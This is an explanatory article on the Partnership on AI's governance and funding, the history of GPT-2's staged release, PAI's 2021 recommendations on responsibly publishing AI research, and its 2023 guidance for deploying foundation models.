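# The Partnership on AI's guidance on publishing AI research and releasing models

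## The Partnership on AI and the dispute over releasing AI models

The Partnership on AI (PAI) is an American nonprofit that brings together technology companies, universities, civil society groups and media organisations to develop shared advice on artificial intelligence. It issued guidance on publishing research papers in 2021 and on releasing models in 2023. AI researchers had long published nearly everything they did, but as their systems got better at producing convincing text and images, some developers began to hold work back for fear that others would misuse it. Other developers objected that secrecy would leave a few rich companies in control of the technology. PAI's members include developers on both sides, which helps explain why it took up the question and why its advice was cautious.

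### Who belongs to PAI, and on what terms

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft launched PAI on 28 September 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that the group would fill the rest of its board from universities and nonprofits and did not intend to lobby governments. Apple had worked with the founders before the launch and, as IBTimes UK reported, then joined formally as a sixth founding member. Its representative, Tom Gruber, took a board seat in January 2017 along with six other new directors, according to THE Journal's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017). Because Apple joined after the launch, PAI names five founding companies in its anniversary timeline and six in its older *Frequently Asked Questions*.

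PAI calls its member organisations Partners. In a July 2026 press release it said it had more than 150, although it had counted 142 on its *Our Partners* page in late June. The Partners listed in *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) include Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the American Civil Liberties Union, the BBC, UNICEF and the Korea AI Safety Institute. Anthropic, a leading developer of large AI models, is not listed.

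PAI's founding companies initially funded it through multi-year grants. In 2025, companies supplied 53% of its revenue and philanthropies 47%. PAI has named the Ford, MacArthur, Knight and Sloan foundations among its philanthropic funders. Luminate, another of them, lists a general grant of $500,000 over 24 months from 2020. In *Transparency and Governance*, PAI explains that its main corporate funding is not earmarked and is legally charitable, so that no company can buy influence over a particular programme.

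PAI's bylaws require as many directors from nonprofits as from companies. The board began with six of each, and Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind share one seat, which alternates between them each year. Directors approve the overall strategy but, according to PAI, do not decide the conclusions of individual projects, even when those conclusions would cost the founding companies money. If PAI keeps to these rules, no company can remove a sentence it dislikes. Softer influence is harder to rule out, since companies hold half the seats and provide more than half the money, and nothing obvious prevents a company from withdrawing its funding.

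PAI's board must approve each application to join. Companies that join make a yearly charitable contribution, which PAI used to call membership dues. The other published conditions are light. PAI's *Tenets* describe members as organisations that "endeavor to uphold" general aims, including open research and dialogue on the implications of AI. Its community guidelines (Partnership on AI, 2019) govern conduct at its events and let PAI exclude a person from its work at its own discretion.

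PAI's *Our Partners* page lists "adopting PAI recommendations" among the ways a Partner can take part, along with attending PAI's meetings and sharing its resources with colleagues. Neither that page nor the governance page states a duty to follow PAI's publications or a penalty for ignoring them. A company could therefore help draft a recommendation against releasing some kind of model, then release such a model without breaking any membership rule stated on either page.

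### What a developer can release

A modern AI model learns by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit its training data. The largest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019, had about 1.5 billion weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and train it further for their own purposes.

Open release means making at least a model's weights publicly available, as the BigScience research community did with its language model BLOOM. Under restricted access, people use the model only through an interface that the developer controls. OpenAI first offered GPT-3 this way, keeping the weights on its servers while users sent text and received text back. In a staged release, the developer releases the model in steps and checks the effects of each step before taking the next, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

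There are more options than these, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges them in six levels. Irene Solaiman wrote the paper at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Four years earlier, she was the first author of OpenAI's report on GPT-2.

| Level | What outsiders get | Examples from Solaiman |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher |
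| Gradual or staged | More of the system over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A simple interface on the developer's servers | Midjourney, ChatGPT |
| Cloud or API | Programmatic access, sometimes with further training | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | GPT-J, BLOOM |

Staged release does not fit neatly into this order, because it is a schedule that can end at any degree of access. Solaiman notes that GPT-2, which was released in stages, can now be downloaded. At several levels of access, a developer must decide whether to open a model to everyone or only to people it has approved. A developer may also publish some materials besides the model and withhold others. Training data and evaluation results help outsiders study a system's risks, while training code and configuration settings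 help them build a copy.

Solaiman also charted how developers released their systems between 2018 and 2022. Language models with fewer than six billion parameters (weights) tended to be more open. More powerful models, especially those from large companies, tended to be closed, and closed models became more common after GPT-2. She offers risk as one explanation. Another is that large companies were the ones able to build such models and had commercial reasons to keep them closed. The chart cannot separate the two explanations, because most of the most capable models came from the richest developers.

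### Why publishing weights cannot be undone

A developer that hosts its own model can cut off a user, repair a fault or shut the model down, because every request passes through its machines. It has no such control over copies that other people have downloaded. If the developer deletes the download page, those copies still work and their holders can pass them to anyone. The developer usually has no list of who the holders are. Solaiman adds that users can more easily weaken or disable safety controls, such as content filters, on a model they have downloaded.

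Giving the weights only to approved researchers offers limited protection, because people share files within their own circles and weights can leak. In 2022 the weights of Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, leaked twelve days after the company opened a hosted version and before it released the weights itself. Size offers some protection, because ordinary personal computers cannot run the largest models, but this protection weakens as computing gets cheaper and other firms rent out the necessary machines.

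A developer can correct the mistake of withholding a model by publishing it later, but it cannot undo a release. This is the main argument for waiting when the risks are unclear. Waiting also has drawbacks. Outsiders cannot properly audit a system they can only query, and decisions about it stay with a handful of companies, mostly in Western countries. Some users benefit from a release being permanent, because nobody can take a downloaded model away from them.

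### GPT-2 and the first staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. GPT-2 could continue a prompt for several fairly coherent paragraphs, but it could also repeat itself, switch topic abruptly or describe fires burning under water. On subjects common in its training data, about half its samples were reasonable.

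In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was publishing a research paper and a small version of GPT-2 but withholding the larger versions, the dataset and the training code. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure it was right. OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, but said its decision would limit how many organisations could do so at first and give the field time for discussion.

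People immediately began to dispute OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. The next day, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post on the website fast.ai, set out a case for releasing the model because its writer thought that side had so far had little thoughtful input. The writer agreed that judging malicious use takes people from several fields, and did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model.

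The version released in February had 124 million parameters (OpenAI first reported 117 million). In May, OpenAI released a 355-million-parameter version, reasoning that many others could already train a system of similar ability, and gave outside research groups access to the two larger versions. It released the 774-million-parameter version in August and the full 1.5-billion-parameter version in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) gave OpenAI's account of the nine months in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*.

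Four universities studied the model during that time: Cornell, Oregon, Texas at Austin, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. OpenAI's terms for sharing the model required a research group to submit any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. The group could not publish without OpenAI's approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. These limits were enforceable against the researchers, while OpenAI's own release schedule depended only on its own decision.

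The findings were mixed. Cornell's survey had people rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten, and they gave the 355-million-parameter version 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest version 6.91. OpenAI treated the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. Middlebury's researchers showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to produce propaganda by doing so themselves for four ideologies, including jihadist Islamism and white supremacy. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of text from the largest version, but in August the company had estimated that a detector would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy to be effective.

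OpenAI also reported no strong evidence of misuse, but this is limited support for staged release. The company had mostly monitored public forums, and it acknowledged that it could not rule out misuse by states or sophisticated criminals. Even if there was little misuse during the nine months, that would not show that the delay prevented any, since the model may have been less dangerous than OpenAI had feared.

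Replication also made the test harder to interpret. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish his replica but decided against it after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two researchers at Brown University, published theirs that month, partly to show that replication was feasible. People could therefore already get a similar model by the time OpenAI completed the last step of its release. OpenAI acknowledged that larger models had appeared since August and said it had kept to its plan so that others would have a complete example of a staged release.

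### How the question came to PAI

A single company can achieve little by withholding research if its rivals publish, which gave PAI an opportunity to get involved. In early March 2019, about three weeks after the GPT-2 announcement, PAI and OpenAI hosted a dinner together. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* (Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, 2019) describes how the guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company deciding whether to publish a new system with its paper, code, training data and trained model. Some groups considered a breakthrough in generating video, and others a tool for finding weaknesses in software or a model for conversation and reading.

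Several guests doubted that a review could stop publication for good, because another laboratory would probably reach the same result within months or a few years. They thought it more realistic to ask what a delay could achieve and who would use the time. Many also said it is easier to steer a project at the design stage than to withhold it once it is finished.

A short survey afterwards drew answers from 20 researchers, a sample PAI called unscientific. One sizeable group thought openness was still the best rule in almost all cases. Another favoured review before publication, and others preferred sharing within trusted circles. They agreed that any restrictions on publication should follow rules shared across the field, not rules each organisation invented for itself. This amounted to asking for a body like PAI, but 20 people, many of them guests at PAI's own event, are weak evidence of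 what the field wanted.

In June 2019 OpenAI and the Partnership on AI (PAI) began a joint project on publication norms. PAI explained on its project page why the rules of other fields were hard to borrow. Someone who finds a security flaw in a program tells the company that makes it and gives the company time to fix it before going public. A researcher who learns to make realistic fake video has nobody obvious to tell, because the weakness lies in human eyesight.

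PAI also worried that careful people could lose out. If one company delayed a release to build safeguards, a competitor might use the time to launch its own system. A company might also claim to be acting responsibly when it only wanted to protect its intellectual property. PAI collected ways of holding back that stopped short of secrecy, such as setting a publication date in advance or waiting until a rival is close to publishing similar work. It still thought that publishing as openly as possible was the responsible course in most cases.

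In May 2021 PAI brought this work together in six recommendations on publishing AI research responsibly, addressed to individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. In October 2023 it published its Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment, which is for developers of foundation models. These models are trained on large datasets and can serve many tasks, and others build on them.

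## The 2021 recommendations on publishing AI research

The Partnership on AI (PAI) published its six recommendations in the white paper *Managing the Risks of AI Research* on 6 May 2021, after two years of workshops and consultations. Rosie Campbell of PAI led the project and the writing. PAI thanks staff from Google, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*, among others, for significant contributions. People at OpenAI, DeepMind, Facebook and Microsoft gave feedback. PAI says the paper does not represent the views of any member organisation.

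PAI found little agreement among researchers at its events. Some thought the effects of their work on society were not part of their job, while others felt responsible but did not know what to do. Many agreed that AI should be beneficial but disagreed strongly about how much openness to give up to achieve this. Whittlestone (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, had attributed such disputes to differences in beliefs and values, and called for a better understanding of them. PAI decided that AI research was moving too fast to wait for a consensus.

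It also published two case studies of how other fields had handled dangerous information. *What the AI Community Can Learn From Sneezing Ferrets* (2020) covers a dispute over bird flu research, and *What Responsible AI Can Learn From the Race to Fix Meltdown* (2021) covers two security flaws in computer processors.

In the white paper, PAI uses "downstream consequences" for the effects of research on society, usually once someone applies the research. It counts preprints, blog posts and open-source code as publication, along with conference and journal papers.

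### What PAI asked of researchers

PAI asks researchers to state in their papers what the work contributes and why they did it, its possible downstream consequences, and how much computing power it used, even when a conference does not require this. Readers cannot weigh a risky method's benefits against its dangers if its inventors never explain what it is for. PAI does not expect every project to have a socially useful application or authors to foresee every harm. It acknowledges that many researchers may not feel equipped for the task and describes the exercise as a way to build the skill gradually.

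The length of the discussion should be in proportion to the paper's contribution. All work that improves facial recognition, for example, carries the risk that governments will use it for surveillance, and repeating this in every paper would not help. PAI therefore asks authors to concentrate on what their own work newly makes possible. For a small improvement, a few sentences and a citation to a fuller discussion are enough, while a major advance should be discussed at length.

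PAI gives several reasons for researchers to report how much computing power they used. Others need the figure to repeat the work, and training large models harms the environment. The figure also helps people estimate who could copy the result. Few groups can reproduce a model that takes thousands of specialised processors to train, but almost anyone can reproduce one that trains overnight on a single graphics card. This estimate is rough, because someone who already knows that a method works may need fewer attempts than its inventors did. If the inventors publish the trained weights, the figure no longer helps with this estimate, because others can copy the model without training it.

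PAI also asks researchers to make conversations about downstream consequences a normal part of their work. They can hold a seminar on a project's possible effects, ask colleagues and managers what they foresee, or work with people from other disciplines. PAI also suggests design fiction, in which people invent a future product or story to think through what a technology might do. Researchers can do these things with little effort and without anyone's permission, but they face no penalty if they don't.

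### What PAI asked of research leaders

PAI asks leaders of laboratories and research teams to review downstream consequences early, including when a team is first forming its ideas. Many guests at PAI's 2019 dinner had favoured this approach. PAI thought that if teams dealt with risks in advance, conferences and journals would rarely need to withhold a paper.

PAI supports this with cases in which institutions had to publicly withdraw or suspend something they had released. Microsoft suspended its Twitter chatbot Tay in 2016, less than a day after launch, because it had picked up abusive language from users. MIT withdrew an image dataset whose labels included slurs. PAI claims only that more thought beforehand might have prevented some such incidents, which seems fair. But both products were faulty, so these cases are weak evidence that an early review would catch a method that works well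 and that someone else later abuses.

A review can range from a regular conversation to a formal approval process, and PAI wants more thorough reviews for high-stakes work and large advances. It suggests splitting a seminar into people who think of possible misuses and people who think of remedies, adding a social scientist to the team, and consulting groups the technology might harm. PAI also asks organisations to discuss their review process publicly, because companies that already had one rarely disclosed the details.

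PAI considered a stricter model, the institutional review boards that check federally funded American research on human subjects. These boards protect study participants and generally ignore effects on everyone else. Much AI research is also privately funded and outside their reach. PAI conceded that its informal alternative was less rigorous, but hoped that organisations would learn enough from trying it to design a stricter process.

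It also asks leaders to praise researchers who point out negative downstream consequences. Researchers have good reasons to keep quiet, since a funder might withdraw, a conference might reject the paper on ethical grounds, or a rival might publish first while a review drags on. PAI thinks visible support from senior people would make it safer to speak up. That support would remove the fear of annoying one's boss, but a laboratory head cannot stop a competitor from publishing first.

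### Peer review and the separate review of risk

Researchers need publications to get jobs and grants, so conferences and journals have more influence over them than PAI does. PAI asks these venues to have peer reviewers judge papers partly on how they address the downstream consequences of the research. Venues can require a separate statement, as the AI conference NeurIPS did in 2020, or let authors discuss the consequences anywhere in the paper.

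Reviewers would judge the discussion's breadth, depth and relevance, much as they judge whether a paper engages properly with earlier research, and tell the authors if it falls short. A thin discussion can therefore lower a reviewer's opinion of a paper. PAI does not want peer reviewers to decide whether a paper is too risky to publish.

PAI asks each venue to set up a separate review, by experts from several disciplines, to make that decision. A machine learning specialist can tell whether an experiment is sound, but may know little about fraud or political violence. The experts would consider papers good enough to accept that someone has flagged as posing a significant risk.

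The experts would first look for a way to publish the work in some form. PAI's examples are cutting parts that would help malicious users, releasing the work in stages, and giving the code only to vetted people. PAI does not rank these options, and it admits that the experts will not always find a solution, in which case they can still withhold the paper. Papers that demonstrate an attack need particular care, because the authors have to warn others of a weakness without giving out the means to exploit it.

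PAI strongly warns venues against judging a paper only by the severity of the risks its authors describe. If venues rejected candid authors and published evasive ones, researchers would learn to disclose less. The experts should also look for dangers that the authors missed. This protection is incomplete because PAI objects only to relying solely on the authors' account, so an author can still get a paper rejected by disclosing a danger that nobody else would have noticed.

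The separate review also addresses a gap in the proportionality rule. A small improvement to a technology with well-known harms can make it just good enough for widespread abuse. Asking the authors to list the familiar harms again would achieve little, so PAI would have the experts consider whether to delay or withhold the paper.

PAI kept wide publication as the default so that society gets the benefits and other people can find and fix the problems. It reserved restrictions, even redaction and staged release, for "rare cases" where the risks outweigh the benefits of open publication.

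The recommendations set no threshold for a significant risk and did not specify who should flag a paper or how authors might appeal. They left each venue to divide the work between editors, referees and ethics experts, because AI conferences, workshops and journals operate differently. Two conferences could therefore follow PAI's advice and reach opposite decisions about the same paper.

### One risky method, from proposal to publication

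PAI illustrates its advice on reporting with methods for manipulating video. People can use these to make non-consensual deepfakes, which are realistic videos of real people doing things they never did. PAI would have the inventors name a legitimate use, such as swapping actors' faces in films, and point to remedies, such as software that detects altered images.

Suppose a university team proposes a method for putting one person's face on another person's body using a single photograph, where earlier methods needed hundreds. The head of the laboratory asks about misuse while the team can still drop the project or decide to build a detector alongside it. At a seminar, a student points out that the method would expose anyone with one picture online to fake sexual videos, which had mostly threatened people with many published photographs. The head of the laboratory thanks her for raising it.

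If the team goes ahead, it explains the use in film in its paper, discusses the abuse at length because the advance is large, and reports that training took two days on one graphics card. On its project page, PAI also suggests asking who might want to misuse the work, whether they have the skill and money, and how soon another group would discover the same thing. Many people could afford one card, so the answers here are discouraging.

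Peer reviewers then assess the science and the quality of the discussion. If the discussion had been two vague sentences about "possible misuse", they would mark the paper down and ask for more. If nobody flags the paper as a significant risk, the conference publishes it in full. If someone does, the separate experts have several choices.

| Experts' decision | What outsiders get | Main weakness in this case |
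|---|---|---|
| Publish in full | Paper, code and trained model | Anyone can make the videos at once |
| Redact | Paper without some technical details | A skilled reader may work out what is missing |
| Release in stages | A weaker version first, the full one after checks | Even the weaker version may be good enough for abuse |
| Restrict access | Paper for everyone, code for vetted people | Someone has to check who is a genuine researcher |
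| Withhold | Nothing from this conference | The authors can publish elsewhere |

Restricting access to the code and the trained model probably does the most good here, because many abusers would need ready-made software. A capable programmer could still rebuild the method from the paper. According to PAI's project page, such measures mostly make misuse slower and less convenient, which reduces the number of people who bother and allows time to prepare. In this case the extra time would help only if somebody used it to improve detection.

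Authors who delay publication may also lose credit to a faster rival. On the same page, PAI suggests that they publish a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short code computed from its text. Anyone could later check that the finished paper matches the code, but nobody could read the paper from it. Authors could also give employers a list of papers that a journal had accepted and then delayed at the authors' request.

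### The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's stricter proposal

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a nonprofit research group, held two public workshops with PAI in May 2020 and sent it a submission, *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020), that September. The institute's six recommendations included using outside expert panels or benchmarks to guide publication decisions, extending page limits so that authors could report failed experiments, and creating a network of peers to assess models from the viewpoint of different social groups. It also asked for impact statements at all conferences, and for researchers to publish the results they expected before starting a project.

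The last recommendation was to change peer review, and one proposed way was to score each paper's risk. A venue would list possible harms and weight each by how dangerous it is. Reviewers would rate the likelihood of each harm from 0 to 5, multiply each rating by the harm's weight and add up the results. The venue would then average the reviewers' totals. If the average exceeded a fixed limit, the venue could reject the paper immediately, send it to outside experts, or publish it under stricter conditions.

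The face-swapping paper can serve as an example again, with invented numbers. If fake sexual video has a weight of 5 and political deception a weight of 3, a reviewer who rates them 4 and 2 gives the paper a total of 26. A second reviewer who rates them 3 and 1 gives it 18. The average is 22, so a conference with a limit of 20 would act and one with a limit of 25 would not. Scoring is useful because it makes reviewers consider the same list of harms, but the result depends on weights and a limit that somebody has to choose, and the institute proposed neither. It did suggest that publishers track how often the method raised false alarms and adjust it.

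The institute took the possible damage from strict rules seriously, including the risk of a "black market" where research rejected by journals would circulate without criticism from other experts. It thought this unlikely because AI researchers need reputable publications for their careers. That answer is not very convincing, since PAI itself noted that AI research sometimes bypasses peer review.

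The institute also feared that people with a financial interest in a model could use talk of responsible release to suppress unwelcome findings about it, or that reviewers could exaggerate the dangers of work by marginalised researchers. It proposed that publishers keep a public list of rejected papers, with reasons, and let authors appeal. Such a list would make bias easier to spot, but it would also show malicious readers which papers reviewers had found most dangerous.

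PAI's white paper overlaps with the submission on impact statements, flexible page limits and wider criteria for peer review. The overlap does not show that the institute persuaded PAI, because PAI had many sources besides the joint workshops it cites, and NeurIPS already required impact statements. PAI did not adopt the numerical score, the public list or the appeal.

### The harms PAI expected from its own advice

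PAI devoted a chapter to how its own recommendations might go wrong. The simplest problem is that following them takes time. Researchers already race to meet conference deadlines and there are too few peer reviewers, so every extra page of discussion takes effort away from other work. If the rules seem slow, arbitrary or easy to satisfy with empty phrases, researchers may resent them and resist better rules later.

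A review can also create false confidence. Researchers who have filled in every section may believe they have covered every danger and stop looking. PAI thought this false confidence could be more dangerous than simply overlooking a risk, especially if people treat the review as a one-time event.

Requiring authors to discuss risks may also create bad incentives. Authors might hide serious risks or understate their contribution so that they have to write less, although they also need to convince reviewers that their work is new. Companies might write at length about minor problems to draw attention away from harms central to their business. An honest discussion of misuse could also give criminals ideas. For that last problem, PAI proposed requiring the discussion for review but cutting the sensitive parts before publication.

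PAI also worried that a culture of having to constantly justify their work might discourage researchers from doing basic science with no obvious use, much of which has turned out to be valuable. Reviewers may also misunderstand harmless work and reject it.

PAI did not fully resolve the problem that people disagree about what counts as harm. Values differ between individuals and cultures, and most papers are in English, which makes it harder for some researchers to explain their view. PAI suggested international human rights law as common ground. Reviewers could check a paper against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and ask which vulnerable groups it might affect. For the face-swapping method, they could start with the right to privacy. Human rights law is less helpful with the harder question of how much risk to accept for a given benefit.

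### What PAI left undone

PAI called its recommendations a first step and listed work that remained. It wanted a database of experts who could advise on risk, though it noted that reviewing is usually unpaid and that outsiders might not be able to afford to do it. It also wanted AI research sorted into risk levels, as biologists sort laboratory work by the precautions it needs. Its warning signs included techniques that let people do something on a vastly larger scale, research involving vulnerable communities, and research that enables the impersonation of humans. The face-swapping method would show at least two of these. PAI did not define the levels, so venues had no agreed way to tell which papers needed a separate review.

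It also encouraged the field to consider an advisory body like the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on biological research that could be misused. The United States created the board after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. PAI hoped the AI field would not need a disaster before creating such a body. It also had doubts about the board's power because of what had happened with two papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus.

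Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered the virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for humans in flu research. In late 2011 the board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the papers without certain details. In a comment quoted in The Scientist's *Federal Biosecurity Panel Speaks*, its members argued that the potential harm of full publication exceeded the benefits.

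In February 2012 experts convened by the World Health Organization recommended publishing everything. *Science* then chose to delay its paper and eventually publish it in full, according to The Scientist's *Bird Flu Paper Publication Delayed*. The NSABB met again in late March to consider revised versions. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reported a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific corrections. The majority now thought the papers would not help anyone misuse the virus in the near term, and that the findings could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The minority thought Fouchier's paper could still directly help someone do harm. Richards's *Flu Review Criticized* described a letter in which Michael Osterholm, a board member, criticised how the board had reached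 its decision.

PAI concluded that the reversal left it uncertain whether anyone would have followed the board's original advice. The timing gives more reason for doubt than PAI expressed, because *Science* had chosen full publication more than a month before the board changed its mind. A government, however, could enforce a delay. CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) reported that the Dutch authorities were using export-control law to stop Fouchier from sending his revised paper to *Science*, even after American officials had dropped their objections.

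The board's members also wrote that researchers should deal with such risks early, well before a manuscript is ready, as PAI later asked of laboratory leaders. They added that biology urgently needed a secure way to share sensitive findings with people who had a legitimate need for them. PAI's option of giving code to vetted people depends on the same kind of system, which biology still lacked in 2012, although it is a much older field than AI and had a government board.

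PAI also had no firm answer to its earlier worry that companies might pass off commercial secrecy as caution. It suggested that authors disclose their funding more fully and report any changes their employers made to a paper, but it did not know how anyone would enforce this.

Companies also often turned research into products with no clear step between the two, and conferences don't control product launches. AI had nothing comparable to the safety standards and ways of holding firms to account that aviation and other dangerous industries had established. PAI asked companies to work with others on common protocols for deploying AI systems and to share what they learned, but it did not try to write those protocols in 2021.

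## The 2023 guidance on deploying foundation models

By 2023 the public was using chatbots built on foundation models, and the Partnership on AI (PAI) took up the deployment work it had left undone in 2021. The Partnership on AI (2023) released its Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment in London on 24 October, a week before the British government's AI safety summit. It invited public comments until 15 January 2024 and expected to publish an update that spring.

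PAI wrote the guidance for "model providers", its term for organisations that train foundation models on which others may build. The guidance did not cover companies that only build products on someone else's model, as PAI acknowledged the following spring in *Balancing Safety and Accessibility for Open Foundation Models*. PAI later added advice for them. It meant the guidance to complement regulation, and in comments to an American government agency it described the guidance as a voluntary framework (Partnership on AI, 2024).

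The 2021 recommendations dealt mainly with papers, which a conference or journal can refuse to publish. A company can release its own model without the approval of any such body, so PAI addressed companies directly. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, released for comment in October 2023, gives only the name and purpose of each guideline. The website of the same name adds the detailed practices. A developer chooses a type of model and a type of release, and the website displays what PAI suggests for that combination.

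### Choosing a model type

PAI divides foundation models into three types. It defines each type and lists a few questions to help developers decide which one applies. A "yes" to any of a type's questions is enough to place a model in that type.

| Model type | Definition | Questions, in short | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized Narrow Purpose | Models for narrow tasks, with limited general ability and less potential for harm | Is the task narrow and well defined? Are the model's abilities less useful elsewhere? Is the risk of misuse lower? | Music generators |
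| Advanced Narrow and General Purpose | Models that generate text, images, audio or video, and some narrow models in high-consequence fields such as biology | Do people struggle to tell its output from reality? Could it help with impersonation, disinformation, or chemical, biological or cyber attacks? Is it useful across many contexts? Does it handle several kinds of media? | GPT-4, Claude, Llama, GitHub Copilot |
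| Paradigm-shifting or Frontier | Cutting-edge general-purpose models that significantly advance on the current state of the art | Is it significantly more capable than the current state of the art? Do its size or computing power greatly exceed current standards? Does it show self-learning beyond current AI? Does the developer let it run commands or act directly in the real world? | Extremely large multimodal models |

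Multimodal models work with more than one kind of material, such as text and images.

The types overlap. Suppose a company's music generator can imitate a real singer well enough to fool listeners. PAI uses music generators as an example of specialized models, but it also counts a narrow model as Advanced if people have difficulty telling its output from reality. When a model does not fit into one category, PAI tells developers to choose the type of higher capability, so the company should treat its generator as Advanced. If it releases the weights, this nearly doubles the number of guidelines that apply to it.

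### Choosing a release type

PAI uses four release types, fewer than the six levels of access in Solaiman's scheme. It calls open release "open access" and restricted access "restricted API and hosted access". (An API is an interface through which other programs use the model.) Under closed development, only the developer's staff and a few outside testers can use the model. A research release demonstrates a technique or shares an altered version of an existing model, usually one that would need considerable work before anyone could sell it.

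The guidance has no separate release type for staged release. PAI tells developers to select their current stage and return to the website as their plans progress. It also encourages them to go through the guidance again after a major update, such as adding video to a text model or connecting a model to live databases.

A developer who wants to avoid the stricter advice could be tempted to classify a release as research. A release qualifies if the answer to any one of PAI's questions is yes, and one of them is only whether the release is meant to showcase research artifacts. PAI has a rule about choosing the higher type for models, but not for releases. PAI does write that the research category is for work of restricted usefulness and that the other release types are for full production models. A company that used the category for its best product would be stretching the definition, but nobody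 checks how developers classify their releases.

### The 22 guidelines and the grid

Each list that a developer receives is a selection from 22 guidelines, which PAI groups by stage.

| Stage | Guidelines |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Scan for new risks; practise responsible iteration; assess security weaknesses; produce a pre-systems card; set up risk management |
| Before deployment | Evaluate the model internally; arrange external evaluations; carry out red-teaming; report the model's impacts and "key ingredients"; write documentation for other developers; set up safeguards |
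| After deployment | Monitor the model; report incidents; plan how to retire it; develop standards for transparency reports |
| Societal impact, at every stage | Support outside inspection of models and data; source labour responsibly; assess effects on human rights; open feedback channels; measure environmental effects; disclose synthetic content; disclose severe risks to jobs |

Red-teaming means having people deliberately attack or misuse a model to find its weaknesses.

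PAI sorts the practices under each guideline into baseline practices, which are the suggested minimum for meeting the guidance, and recommended practices, which go beyond it. For example, the baseline for labour includes paying the people who label training data more than the local living wage, while surveying them about working conditions is recommended. For certain models, some guidelines have only recommended practices, so a developer can skip those guidelines and still meet the minimum.

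In its October 2023 document, PAI explained that the guidelines are more extensive for more capable models and more available releases. On the website as it stood in July 2026, eleven of the twelve combinations had a list. These are the numbers of guidelines in each:

| Model type | Open access | Restricted access | Closed development | Research release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized | 10 | 11 | 5 | 8 |
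| Advanced | 19 | 19 | 5 | 10 |
| Frontier | No list, only advice | 22 | 8 | 13 |

The number of guidelines mostly follows PAI's principle. The lists for closed development are short because few people can use those models, and a frontier model under restricted access gets all 22 guidelines. But frontier models under open access, which should get the most advice under that principle, have no list. A developer determined to publish the weights of a frontier model therefore gets less practical help than one who publishes a music generator. PAI may have thought that a list would look like permission. The developer could still use the list for Advanced models, but PAI does not suggest it.

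Some details also look like editing mistakes. Helping outsiders inspect a model and its training data is a baseline practice for a specialized model behind an interface, but only a recommended one for a far more capable Advanced model. In the list for frontier models in closed development, the text on the pre-systems card appears under the security heading. When PAI reissued that list in 2024 as a checklist, also titled *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, it restored the security practices and left the card out. Until then, readers could not tell whether PAI wanted a card for a model that the public would never use. These slips would matter a great deal to anyone using the lists as a standard, though they matter little to a company looking for ideas.

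### Steps before a release

Responsible iteration means building and releasing a frontier model in small steps. Before development, the company forecasts what the model will be able to do. It then starts with a small version, tests it, deals with any risks and updates the forecast. It tries the finished model in a limited, experimental setting and studies the effects before considering full deployment. These steps are all baseline practices for frontier models under restricted access. PAI also recommends keeping a record of what went wrong at each step.

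Responsible iteration extends staged release back into training, when the company can still change the design easily. The method depends on small models revealing the risks of larger ones, but PAI warned in its 2024 comments that dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly in frontier models. A company could therefore find no problems in its small models and still find dangerous capabilities in the full version. PAI called responsible iteration a less-explored safeguard and expected its advice to change as people learned more.

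When developers release a model, they often publish a system card, which describes its abilities, its risks and the tests they ran. PAI asks frontier developers to write an early version, called a pre-systems card, before research begins and to update it as they work. This card covers the planned training data, tests, safety evaluations and development team. PAI also recommends adding a "safety case", a written explanation of why the model is safe enough to develop, and showing the card to independent experts.

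If the card were public, outsiders could compare what the company planned with what it did and notice, for instance, that it had dropped an evaluation as a rival's launch approached. PAI describes the card's purpose as disclosure, but its baseline practices mention only regulators as readers, and only where they require the card. A company could therefore meet the minimum without any outsider reading the card.

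Another problem with the card is that the company has to write it before research begins, but whether the model is a frontier model depends largely on how it compares with other models when it is finished. A company planning a training run of unprecedented size can be fairly sure its model will qualify, but one that expects only to match its rivals may find out too late that it should have written a card.

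### Tests by outsiders

PAI includes external evaluation in the baseline for Advanced models released openly or under restricted access, and for frontier models released under restricted access or for research. Developers should give outside researchers controlled access, address the risks they find, adapt deployment plans, and record the methods and results. For frontier models, evaluators should also have enough access, computing power and time before deployment. For frontier models under restricted access, PAI also asks for an independent audit, but notes that nobody has yet worked out how to audit such models robustly.

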